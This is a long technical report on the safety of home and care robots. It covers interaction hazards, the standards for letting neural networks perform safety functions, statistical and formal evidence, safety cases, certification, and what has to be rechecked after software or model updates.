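Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks better limits are not enough. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, a May 2026 interview in IEEE Spectrum, Lee argues that the robot changes what the person does, and the person changes what the robot perceives and does next. In Lee's view, safety therefore "emerges from the relationship" and is not a fixed property of the machine. Lee wants engineers to ask whether the robot's outputs stay within thresholds, and also which human states it will encounter and whether it stays safe across all of them.

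Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognize hazards such as unpredictability and incorrect autonomous decisions, but objects that the draft revision contains no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the relationship between person and robot. The objection is fair even though the draft has a binding annex on safety functions, because a safety function can meet its performance level while the robot startles someone into stepping backward off a kerb.

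The care experiments support Lee's main point. The force filter for dressing worked when people kept still, but the same filter lost nearly all its benefit when they moved. The study of bathing demonstrations also recorded substantial movement by the people being washed, some voluntary and some in response to the washing.

One reply is to narrow the task. Madan and colleagues' robot washes the forearm of someone lying on a bed, and both dressing robots start with the garment already in the gripper. Lee objects that a robot that is safe only in standardized rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid, since children, pets and clutter are normal in a home. That is a good argument against limiting a humanoid in this way, but a care robot does not have to be a humanoid, and one that only washes people in bed can still be very useful. Its manufacturer cannot narrow the range of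 users, however, because the people who need washing are often frail, in pain or unable to keep still.

Better touch sensing partly answers the objection, because a robot that detects where a person is moving can respond before the force becomes harmful. The bathing study recommends sensors that respond to light pressure and cover every region between the joints, rather than very detailed sensing in a few places. *SkinGrip* (2024) describes a soft gripper that wraps around a limb and has capacitive sensors. The researchers set its thresholds at the point where participants reported comfort and confirmed full contact. A plastic film protects the sensors from the wet cloth, but the design is not suitable for showers. Unlike the wrist sensor in the dressing experiments, such a skin can help a monitor locate the contact, and it does not require object recognition.

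The relationship between person and robot is also easier to test than Lee's wording might suggest. Hao and colleagues used seven arm movements, including one that participants improvised, with two garments and fixed rules for ending a trial. A standard could require a similar procedure, first on a moving manikin and then with volunteers. The standard would still need a pass mark, and the committee would have to decide whose movements and pain thresholds to base it on. Lee says that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the working groups that would decide this.

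## Can a learned component perform a safety function?

Some safety limits work only if the robot recognizes what is near it. A laser scanner can measure how far away something is, but a robot that dresses people has to tell a hand from a sleeve, and a robot in a dark hallway may have to tell a man under a dressing gown from a rug. No one can write a short rule that identifies people in every posture and outfit, so engineers train neural networks to do it. If the robot relies on such a network to stop in time, the network is part of a safety function and has to meet the performance level required for that function.

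### The rules for safety-related software

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the basic standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. *AI at work* (2021) explains that ISO 13849-1 and a parallel machinery standard, IEC 62061, derive from IEC 61508. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 2 permits the same rate of dangerous failures as PL d.

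The usual argument against AI rests on one line in Part 3 of IEC 61508, the part that covers software. A table of design techniques lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, though a designer may still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes the line as a warning against AI in general and lists the properties that AI may compromise, including freedom from design faults, predictable behavior and a design that engineers can verify and test.

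Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the line more narrowly. They point out that IEC 61508 treats AI as a way of correcting faults in a control system while it runs, which would make the system unpredictable. A network that detects people does not correct faults, so on this reading the line does not apply to it. The narrow reading fits the wording better but helps manufacturers little, because the network still has to satisfy the rest of Part 3.

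ISO 13849-1 creates much the same difficulty. Its permitted failure rates concern hardware, so designers have to keep faults out of the software through a written specification, structured modules, coding rules, reviews, functional tests and an analysis of every change. For embedded software at PL e, it refers designers to IEC 61508-3.

The code that runs a neural network can go through this process, but the trained parameters cannot. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applies this distinction to the tables of IEC 61508-3. Coding standards suit the software libraries underneath a network but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Test coverage is also much less informative. In ordinary software, a test suite that covers every branch has at least tried both outcomes of each decision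 in the code. A typical network performs the same sequence of multiplications on every image, so one photograph can execute nearly every line and show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI

TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements. It first sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure its safety. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing standards. An example is a simple formula whose coefficients an engineer can check. Class II technology requires additional methods as well, and for class III no known set of methods is sufficient. Deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III, so whether a manufacturer can use a network for safety depends largely on which of the two it falls into. TR 5469 leaves that to be decided case by case for each application.

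The other scale is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | A network that decides whether to stop for a person |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making its decisions | A network that checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes part of the braking program |
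| B2 | Helps develop a function that cannot make such decisions | A tool that drafts code for a fault display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner that affects how often the scanner has to stop the robot |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network that recommends music |

At level D, the existing rules are sufficient for every class of AI. At all other levels, class II technology needs additional requirements, and class III technology has no accepted way to meet the requirements. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning in use, so a person detector that kept training itself in the home could not be part of the safety function.

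Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) claims it for a system that helps operators understand how leaking hydrogen spreads, while an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic. A learned policy inside a safety cage may not qualify, although the arrangement looks similar. An example of level C in TR 5469 is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A policy that often drives toward people makes the safety system act more often, and one that extends a loaded arm can cause the robot to tip over in an emergency stop. On a strict reading, the cage therefore reduces what the manufacturer has to prove about the policy but does not eliminate it.

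In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational safety commission KAN argued that the usage level in a draft of the scheme ignores the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A network that stops a soft, 2 kg feeding arm and one that stops a patient lift would both be at level A1, although a mistake by the second could kill someone. The required performance level can correct for this, but TR 5469 does not specify how much more evidence a network needs at PL d than at PL b.

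### The standards still in preparation

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and Genorma's standards database entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 7.

The new edition changes how the standard treats AI. In BSI's published draft of Part 1, the standard applies on its own to class I software, and in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation, to class II software. The draft of Part 3 is less clear, because the scope published by BSI also names class III. TR 5469 describes the line on AI fault correction as under review, but even if the IEC deletes it, a manufacturer with a class II network will need TS 22440.

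TS 22440 turns the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, and AI tools that help develop safety functions. It sets requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. A robot maker would use it alongside ISO 13849-1.

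The committee draft of the third part of TS 22440, which contains examples, was open for comment until 11 April 2026, according to its entry in Serbia's standards register (ISS, *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*). Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues call TS 22440 the most promising upcoming standard but say that developers cannot use it yet (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, 2026). They found that the machinery standards hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software and offer little guidance on how to meet them.

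### Three million hours

A manufacturer might try to avoid these difficulties by running the robots long enough to show that the network works. Suppose they run for a total of T hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T.

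| Claim | Highest permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 robots running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 42 days |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 125 days |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |

One failure during the trial raises the requirement for PL d to about 4.7 million hours. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and say that such totals are hard to reach in practice. Their SIL 1 figure is higher than the 300,000 hours this calculation gives for the weakest claim at that level.

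A large company could run 1,000 robots for 125 days, so the bigger problem is whether the formula's assumption of a constant failure rate holds. That assumption is reasonable for a transistor, which may fail at any moment in any robot, but a network's mistakes are tied to particular situations. If it overlooks people in one kind of dressing gown, it may do so every time in a home that has one and never in other homes. The trial is then a sample of 1,000 homes, not 3 million independent hours. If no failures occur, the trial shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of homes contain something that causes such a mistake, which could still mean 300 homes among 100,000 customers. A trial from May to early September would also miss dark winter afternoons and heavy blankets.

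The trial also has to represent later use. Suppose each robot encounters a person on the floor once a year. In 125 days, the 1,000 robots have about 342 such encounters, and a clean record shows that the network's miss rate is below about 0.9%. At one fall a year, that rate just meets PL d. For a man who falls every week, the same rate produces 52 times as many failures, about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which meets only PL a. The people who most need the robot to notice a fall would therefore be much less protected than the fleet average.

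Finally, someone has to notice every failure. In a factory, people will see a robot fail to stop and probably report it, but in a bedroom, a woman with dementia may pull her foot away in time and tell no one. If people notice only one failure in five, a record with no reported failures has to cover five times as many hours, or 15 million for PL d. Engineers can protect people during the trial by having a conventional sensor control the brakes while they record what the network would have done. But someone still has to find the moments when both the network and the sensor missed a person. After any change to the network, the hours already accumulated may also no longer count as evidence.

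Testing encounters directly takes much less time. At one dangerous approach a day, the limit for PL d is 1 miss in 42,000, the same as for the safety cage. Showing this takes 126,000 trials without a miss, which would occupy one test rig for 175 days at two minutes per trial. TR 5469 supports this approach, since it recommends adding rare but serious events to the test data in proportion to their risk. Most of the trials would use manikins or simulation, because volunteers could not be asked to lie on the floor that many times. The result would depend on how closely these resemble real people in real homes.

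### Treating mistakes as random failures

Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose a way to fit such evidence into the existing standards. They treat a network as a statistical model whose wrong answers are random failures, and give it part of the allowed failure rate that is normally assigned to hardware. At PL d, for example, the sensors, processor and brakes might account for 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, leaving 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the network. Showing that rate by testing would take 5 million failure-free hours.

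Braband and Schäbe illustrate the idea with a program that sorts objects into two groups by a single number. Suppose a detector gives people an average score of 3 and rugs an average of 0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot stops when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the robot misses 7% of people and stops for 7% of rugs. To miss only 1 person in 42,000, the threshold has to fall to about −1.07, and the robot then stops for 86% of rugs. It is therefore easy to build a detector that is safe but stops too often to be useful. Braband and Schäbe also stress that the designer has to estimate the averages and spreads from samples and justify the assumed distribution. At a miss rate of 1 in 42,000, a small error in the estimates or the distribution can change the result greatly.

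Kurzidem and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems tried to build a detector that would stop a factory robot arm for people but not for driverless vehicles. It used three ceiling cameras pointed at the area around the arm. The team derived a requirement of PL b, two grades below PL d. Their test set of 2,520 images contained 7,532 labeled people, and the detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. The team had deliberately included hard cases, such as people hidden by boxes or covered from head to foot.

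They then calculated how many consecutive images would have to fail before a person went unnoticed. Nine images bring the probability below 10⁻⁵, since 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. As they acknowledge, this works only if the mistakes are statistically independent. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a worker who crouches to tie a shoe is still crouching in the next eight images. If 1 person in 100 is in a posture that the network never recognizes, the miss rate stays at 1% or more, however many images the network receives.

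The comparison also mixes two units. PL b limits failures per hour, whereas 4 × 10⁻⁶ is the probability of missing one person in one sequence of nine images. If people enter the area ten times an hour, that becomes 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too many for PL b. Waiting for nine images at 30 images a second can also lengthen the reaction time by up to 0.3 s, so a base moving at 0.6 m/s toward a person who is walking toward it at 1 m/s would need another 0.48 m of clear space.

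Kurzidem and colleagues added a conventional motion detector to catch people the network missed. This is sensible with a fixed ceiling camera, but the detector would miss someone lying still after a fall. Detecting people's motion is also harder from a robot, because the whole image changes as the robot drives.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that covers infinitely many inputs. Engineers usually try to prove robustness, which means that for a given image x, the network gives the same answer for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε limits the size of the change.

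One method calculates the range of outputs a network can produce from a given range of inputs. Suppose a single neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the robot stops whenever the output exceeds 0.3, the engineer has proved that it stops for every input in those ranges. In a network with many layers, the calculated ranges tend to widen at each layer until they include both "stop" and "go", and the proof fails even if the network is safe. More exact methods give tighter ranges but require much more computation.

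TR 5469 says that some formal verification is possible, but hardly for a whole AI system, and that robustness guarantees are difficult to extend to large networks. Faster methods would help with large networks but would not settle what to prove, since no formula describes all pictures of a person on the floor. A proof about one photograph covers slightly brighter or noisier versions of it, but not a photograph of another man in another hallway. In 2020, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* also said that engineers could not yet turn written standards into specifications that a computer can check.

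Formal proof is more promising for small networks with few inputs. A network that estimates braking distance from speed, load and slope has inputs with known physical ranges, and an engineer can simply require that its estimate never be too short. For image recognition, a statistical requirement is more realistic. Kurzidem and colleagues give the example of requiring that a specified small amount of noise added to clear images cause no more than 0.01% new errors.

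### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on daylight images will still produce an output for an image taken in the dark. An *out-of-distribution detector* is meant to identify inputs unlike the training data, so that the robot can slow down or hand control to a simpler program. A common design compares the network's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Other designs run several networks and treat differences between their outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

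The network's own confidence is a poor substitute because, as TR 5469 warns, classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. TR 5469 also notes that simple limits on each input are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when the inputs have many dimensions. For example, an image may have normal brightness, contrast and color and still show something absent from the training data.

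False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it examines ten images a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar ones, it interrupts the robot 36 times an hour. Every new home is somewhat unfamiliar, so a sensitive detector might stop the robot most often during its first week. The manufacturer can raise the threshold, but then the detector will miss more of the images it should catch.

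The most dangerous mistakes may involve inputs that look familiar. If the man in the hallway looks like one of the rugs in the training data, the detector is unlikely to raise an alarm. The detector can therefore enforce stated operating conditions, for example by slowing the robot when the room is too dark, but it cannot show that the learned component's answers are correct within those conditions.

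### Sensors that fail differently

Two detectors are much better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 1 person in 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors fail once in 10,000 encounters. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, both fail about once in 900. Shared causes account for nearly all of these joint failures, so improving either detector separately would achieve little unless it also reduced them.

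TR 5469 recommends varying the development team, labeling rules, training data, processor, sensor type and AI technology. Using a different type of sensor is the easiest to justify because an engineer can give a physical reason why it should not share the camera's weaknesses. In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, a representative of the Norwegian sensor company Sonair says that ultrasound does not depend on light and works in glare, darkness and dust, and on transparent surfaces that cameras may misread. A camera and an ultrasonic sensor could still share a blind spot behind an armchair, so the manufacturer has to measure how often both miss at once on the finished robot.

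Adding sensors also changes what the learned component has to do. An ultrasonic sensor can detect an obstacle without recognizing it, which is enough for a robot that stops for every obstacle. In feeding or dressing, the network has to determine which contact to allow, and the ultrasonic sensor cannot confirm that the object touching the spoon is a mouth.

### Building a safety case with AMLAS

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building one around a learned component. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a part of the argument. For the robot in the hallway, they might go as follows:

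1. The engineers define the network's role and the hazard it must help control, which is driving into someone on the floor.
2. They translate this into requirements for the network, such as detecting a person lying within 2 m, in stated lighting, even with most of the body covered.
3. They collect data and justify that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the network and record why they chose its design and training method.
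5. They test it against the requirements with separate data.
6. They integrate it into the robot and check it with the actual camera, monitors and fallback controller.

When engineers find a problem at one stage, they return to an earlier one. If the network misses people under blankets, for example, the engineers may need to collect more data, lower the robot's speed or narrow its intended use.

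The second stage can reveal requirements that a general-purpose person detector would not meet. BSI's edition of a standard on safety-related sensors notes that use in public may require detecting wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as people. In a bedroom, a robot that avoids the patient but pulls over her infusion stand can still injure her.

TR 5469 suggests four checks on the data that fit well with AMLAS. Every hazardous scenario should have corresponding data, the data should cover reasonable variations of each scenario, there should be enough data, and the results should remain stable when the input varies slightly. These checks are difficult to apply to falls because real recordings are scarce and private, and a healthy actor lying down on a mat does not fall like an 85-year-old with a broken hip.

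Such an argument gives the assessor more to examine than millions of parameters, because it shows where each claim comes from and which assumption, if false, would undermine it. But neither AMLAS nor TR 5469 specifies how much evidence is enough for PL d. Braband and Schäbe similarly criticize the 2019 draft of UL 4600, a standard for safety cases in autonomous vehicles, for describing what developers should argue but not how. A well-organized safety case can therefore rest on a test set that is much too small.

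### What certifiers have accepted so far

Sonair announced a certificate for its ADAR One sensor on 30 June 2026. According to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, the certificate covers applications up to SIL 2 and PL d and is intended for mobile robots and humanoids, among others. All About Industries reports that the certifier exida issued it, and that the sensor's probability of dangerous failure is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating that figure through failure-free operation would take 20 million hours, or more than two years with 1,000 sensors, so certifiers rely heavily on analyzing components and their faults.

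The certificate covers an ultrasonic sensor, so it is not a precedent for a neural network that recognizes people in images. It also does not certify the robot. Sonair's representative told Machine Design that final approval remains with the integrator and the local authority. A care robot's manufacturer would still have to choose where to mount the sensor, determine the stopping distance and check whether the sensor detects a person under bedding.

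Learned person detectors are already sold for other purposes. SICK's *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* describes a device with built-in AI that senses people, objects and distance around outdoor machines. Such an assistance system can be useful without a performance level if a driver remains responsible for stopping the machine. A care robot alone with a frail person has no driver, so the same detector would have to meet much stricter requirements.

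Certifiers are also developing tests for these products. Test principles from DGUV (2026), the German statutory accident insurance organization, took effect on 1 February 2026 and cover visual systems that distinguish people from objects by their shape. They list a standard on pedestrian targets for testing vehicle safety systems. A target shaped like a pedestrian suits a camera network better than a dark cylinder does, but passing such a test does not demonstrate a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A certificate that assigned a performance level to a learned person detector would be an important precedent, but none is well established in public as of December 2026.

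For now, a manufacturer can most easily justify a network that can add stops but never cancel them. A conventional sensor meets the required performance level, and the network stops the robot in some further situations. TR 5469 places AI that provides additional risk reduction at level C, provided that its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the network to protect the man in the hallway if the scanner's beam passes over him. It would first have to lower the scanner, add another certified sensor or make the robot slow and light enough that hitting him would do no serious harm.

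## What must be checked again after a software update?

A braking test, a certificate or a safety case describes one version of a robot's software. Manufacturers have good reasons to change that version, such as correcting a policy that drops wet cups or overlooks people under blankets. But if every update invalidated all earlier evidence, they would have to produce it all again for each correction, including the 3 million failure-free hours that a claim of PL d can require. Robots in people's homes would then keep known faults because fixing them would cost too much. ISO 13482 has no rule for deciding which evidence remains valid after an update.

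### Change control for ordinary software

Software engineers usually decide what to check again through *change impact analysis*. They compare the new version with the old one line by line, find everything that depends on each changed line, and rerun the tests for those parts. Most also rerun a standard set of older tests, called a *regression suite*, in case they missed a dependency.

Suppose a manufacturer raises a servant robot's top speed from 0.6 to 0.8 m/s by changing one number in the code. With a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 0.8 m/s², the robot now needs 0.56 m to stop instead of 0.345 m. The engineers therefore recheck the scanner's range, the stopping tests and the risk of tipping with the arm extended. They do not need to recheck the gripper's force limit, because they can show that it does not depend on the robot's speed.

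### Why new weights defeat it

Retraining a neural network usually changes most of its parameters, or weights, and most of them contribute to every output. If a policy gives the command π(o, θ) for a sensor reading o and parameters θ, and retraining shifts the parameters by a small amount Δθ, the command changes by roughly (∂π/∂θ)·Δθ. Training chooses Δθ to improve the commands for the recorded readings, but the commands for other readings seldom stay exactly the same. An engineer cannot tell from comparing the old and new parameter files whether the arm will move a millimeter further or reach for a different object, and so has to conclude that the update may have affected everything the robot does.

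*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) concluded that traditional regression testing is infeasible for the models in language software because engineers cannot split them into separate functions. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for robots. A retrained skill comes without a list of changes, engineers can check it only statistically, and a fault may first appear in use.

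Modular design can limit the problem. In Qin and colleagues' simulated robot, a fixed planner calls on skills that each have their own parameters and version number. Retraining one skill leaves the others numerically identical, so engineers can trace any new behavior to the retrained skill. A single VLA that does everything has no such separation. Separate skills can still affect each other physically. If a new grasping policy holds the cup lower, the unchanged navigation policy may knock it against a table edge.

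### How much updated models forget

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still introduce new errors. Suppose an old model identifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and its successor identifies 930. The new model could have corrected 50 of the old model's errors while misidentifying 20 images that the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these 20 errors *negative flips* and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test cases, here 2%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds that the obvious way to update a model, retraining it on the old and new data together, leads to a high rate of negative flips.

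Negative flips, which are trials that the old version passed and the new one fails, are harder to count with robots because no two trials are quite the same. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are random, running the same version twice will turn a success into a failure in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of trials. Engineers would find about 90 negative flips in 1,000 trials without having changed anything. They have to repeat each scene many times or compare only success rates.

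In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) compared success rates on ten simulated household tasks. Their starting policy, a vision-language-action model (VLA) called π0-FAST, succeeded in 59.8% of trials. They collected new demonstrations for the five tasks it did worst, beginning from moments when the policy was uncertain, and retrained it in several ways. Each success rate below comes from 250 trials, except the overall rate, which comes from 500.

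| Retraining method | Five tasks with new data | Five other tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.4% | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| New data only, with very small steps | 34.4% | 91.2% | 62.8% |
| New data only, with a penalty for changing important parameters | 32.0% | 90.8% | 61.4% |
| Old and new data together | 49.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% |

Training on new data alone reduced performance on tasks the update was not meant to change, and severely reduced it on the five tasks it was meant to improve. The first row shows results from the best version the researchers saved during that training. Mixing in the old data worked much better, so a manufacturer that buys a pretrained model without its training data is less able to prevent regressions.

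Other studies find less forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on one task after another by reinforcement learning and observed little forgetting, but removing any one of several factors, including the large pretrained model, brought it back. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that such models keep useful knowledge of earlier tasks even after their performance on those tasks has dropped. That knowledge helps an engineer who can retrain the model, but without retraining, a robot in someone's home would still perform the earlier tasks worse.

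Retraining can also damage abilities that manipulation tests don't measure. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a vision-language model scored 88.87% on POPE, a test that asks whether certain objects are present in a picture. After training on robot movements alone, it scored 0.04%. Guessing would do far better on yes-or-no questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared the robot model OpenVLA with the model it started from and found substantial losses in nearly every category of recognition. The largest losses were for symbols such as traffic signs and arrows, and only color recognition held up. The paper suggests this is because robot recordings contain few symbols. A care robot may lose the ability to recognize the warning symbol on a bottle of descaler for the same reason.

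### A new grasping policy for 10,000 homes

Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 servant robots in use and retrains the grasping policy because it drops wet cups. The safety cage, with its scanner, speed limit, force limit and brakes, stays as it was. A sensible division of the evidence under ISO 13482 would be:

| Evidence from the first assessment | After the update |
|---|---|
| Edges, surface temperature, electrical safety | Stands |
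| Performance levels of the speed limit and protective stop | Stands if the cage's hardware, program and settings are identical |
| Stopping distance and stability | Stands for the loads and arm postures that the cage enforces |
| How often the cage has to intervene | Measure again |
| Grip on hands, drops, spills | Redo |
| Object identification | Redo, including objects the update was not meant to affect |
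| Trials with users, and the manual | Review, and redo if the robot approaches or hands over objects differently |

The fourth row is easy to overlook because a new policy can require a more reliable cage even when the cage's own program has not changed. If the new policy makes three dangerous approaches a day instead of one, the cage can miss only about 1 in 125,000 of them and still match PL d, compared with 1 in 42,000 before.

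Handling hazards need new physical tests, but these can be fairly short. If the laboratory places a dummy hand beside the cup in 3,000 trials and the gripper never closes on the hand, it would probably do so in fewer than 0.1% of comparable situations. At two minutes a trial, this takes 100 hours on one test rig.

When engineers test whether the robot confuses objects, the choice of tests matters more than their number. Fifty household objects form 1,225 pairs, and ten trials of each pair would take 17 days. If only five of the objects are harmful, the most important mix-ups are between a harmful object and a harmless one. Testing those 225 pairs ten times each would take about three days. Ten trials would reveal only frequent mix-ups, so the engineers should test the most dangerous pairs, such as cordial and descaler, many more times.

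The least obvious thing to recheck is whether the robot still moves as its user expects. A woman with poor eyesight may have learned over two years that the cup arrives on her right at armrest height. If the new policy offers it 20 cm higher because the grip is more secure there, she may reach underneath and tip hot tea over her arm, even though the robot moved correctly and gently. ISO 13482 already asks manufacturers to consider normal but unexpected movements, and after an update, a movement can be unexpected because the previous version was so reliable.

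A correction improves something the robot was already supposed to do, while a new skill, such as taking dishes out of a hot oven, changes the intended use. Validation under ISO 13482 is for a specific intended use, so the old validation does not cover the new skill, even if the update changes the same file as the correction did. The manufacturer has to return to hazard identification and may find that the cage needs a heat sensor. European law makes a related distinction with its test of substantial modification.

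Engineers may not notice when an update gives a robot a new ability. For example, an update that improves the grip on wet cups might also let the robot pick up knives for the first time. Engineers should therefore test what the new version can do that the old one could not, and either assess each new ability or block it.

### Updates that went wrong

The best-documented failures concern robot vacuum cleaners and powered wheelchairs. Care robots with learned policies are still rare in homes, so little has been documented about them so far.

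In February 2021, an update left some Roomba i7 and s9 vacuum cleaners bumping into furniture and unable to find their charging docks. *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update* (Griffin, 2021) reported that the maker, iRobot, expected a repair to take several weeks. In the meantime, iRobot restored the old software on affected customers' machines, according to a company statement in The Drinks Business' *‘Drunk’ robot vacuum cleaners are causing havoc in homes*. The same fault in a servant robot carrying a hot kettle could injure someone.

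Powered wheelchairs are medical devices and so fall outside ISO 13482, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes their recalls. The clearest case is a head-control system that steers a wheelchair through smart glasses. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall munevo DRIVE* (2026) warns that the steering could lose its calibration and make the chair veer, collide or tip over, and attributes this to a change in the software design. The patch corrected how the system kept the user's saved profile. The recall covered only 19 units, but it illustrates how a fault in stored settings can affect steering, even though such a fault may not seem safety-related.

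The iBOT, a wheelchair that balances on two wheels, is a more ambiguous example. The FDA cleared a revised version on 30 January 2025. The summary in Innolitics' *K243442 · Mobius Mobility · IMK · Jan 30, 2025 · Physical Medicine* (2025) lists software revisions among the changes and relies on bench tests, with no clinical data. Twelve weeks later the maker began recalling 442 chairs because a software fault could tip them over while balancing. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iBOT PMD* (2025) cites the same clearance. The assessment did not catch the fault, but it is unclear whether the revisions introduced it or an earlier version already had it.

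Updates also repair safety functions. The firmware on 715 Permobil wheelchairs lacked logic that should have stopped them from driving in certain conditions, and the company supplied the missing logic over the mobile network (FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MS Corpus Power Wheelchair* (2026)). Users had to stay out of the chair during installation and check the display for confirmation. According to the FDA, the Belgian company mo-Vis told customers in July 2025 to use the next annual maintenance to correct a joystick that could ignore its neutral setting. Some users may have lived with a known fault for months, so a rule that slowed every correction would also harm people.

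### Keeping the cage locked

The proposals for controlling updates do different jobs, and few of them have a record on robots:

| Proposal | What it contributes | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked safety partition | Preserves the evidence for the cage | Robots, but rarely across a series of updates |
| Fixed regression suite | Catches known faults that return | Ordinary software and simulated robots |
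| Silent parallel running | Compares decisions under real conditions | Mainly automated driving |
| Staged release with rollback | Limits how many people a bad version reaches | Simulated robots; rollback on robot vacuum cleaners |
| Change plan approved in advance | Fixes tests and limits before the change | Medical devices |
| UN Regulation 156 | Controls versions, approval and installation | Road vehicles |
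| Dynamic safety case | Keeps the safety argument current | Mostly on paper |
| ARC-2 | Ties the robot's permissions to measured deviation | Only on paper |

A locked partition puts the cage on a processor or in a protected area of memory that a policy update cannot write to. The manufacturer can prove that the cage is unchanged by comparing its *hash*, a short code calculated from the cage's whole program, before and after the update. This is the most useful proposal for ISO 13482 because the expensive evidence on safety functions remains valid after the update.

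Even an identical program can behave differently if the rest of the robot sends it different data. Qin and colleagues built a shield that blocked movements into forbidden zones. In one experiment, their software never passed it the arm's position, so the shield used a default value that was inside a forbidden zone and blocked every action. In another, the shield received the correct position and removed 98% to 100% of violations on five tasks with one arm. But because a forbidden zone lay across the workspace, it did so mostly by replacing the robot's commands with zeros, and the robot completed none of its tasks.

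Counting violations alone would have made this shield look excellent. After each update, engineers therefore need to confirm that the shield receives the real sensor values and that the robot can still do its work. They also need to check what the shield monitors. Qin and colleagues' shield monitored only one arm, and it removed only 35% of violations on a task with two arms. If an update makes a robot start using its second arm, a shield that was adequate before could stop being adequate, even though the shield itself hasn't changed.

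### Testing before release

A fixed regression suite for the grasping policy might contain every object the robot has dropped, plus the trials with the dummy hand. Such a suite shows whether old faults have returned, but the next version may fail in new ways. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) developed programs that target a policy's failures to gather better training data. The updated policy made those mistakes less often and recovered from more of them, but its remaining failures shifted, so the programs for the earlier version no longer covered them. Engineers therefore need fresh tests for each version, and should keep some of them hidden from the people who train the policy, or training will gradually fit the policy to the tests.

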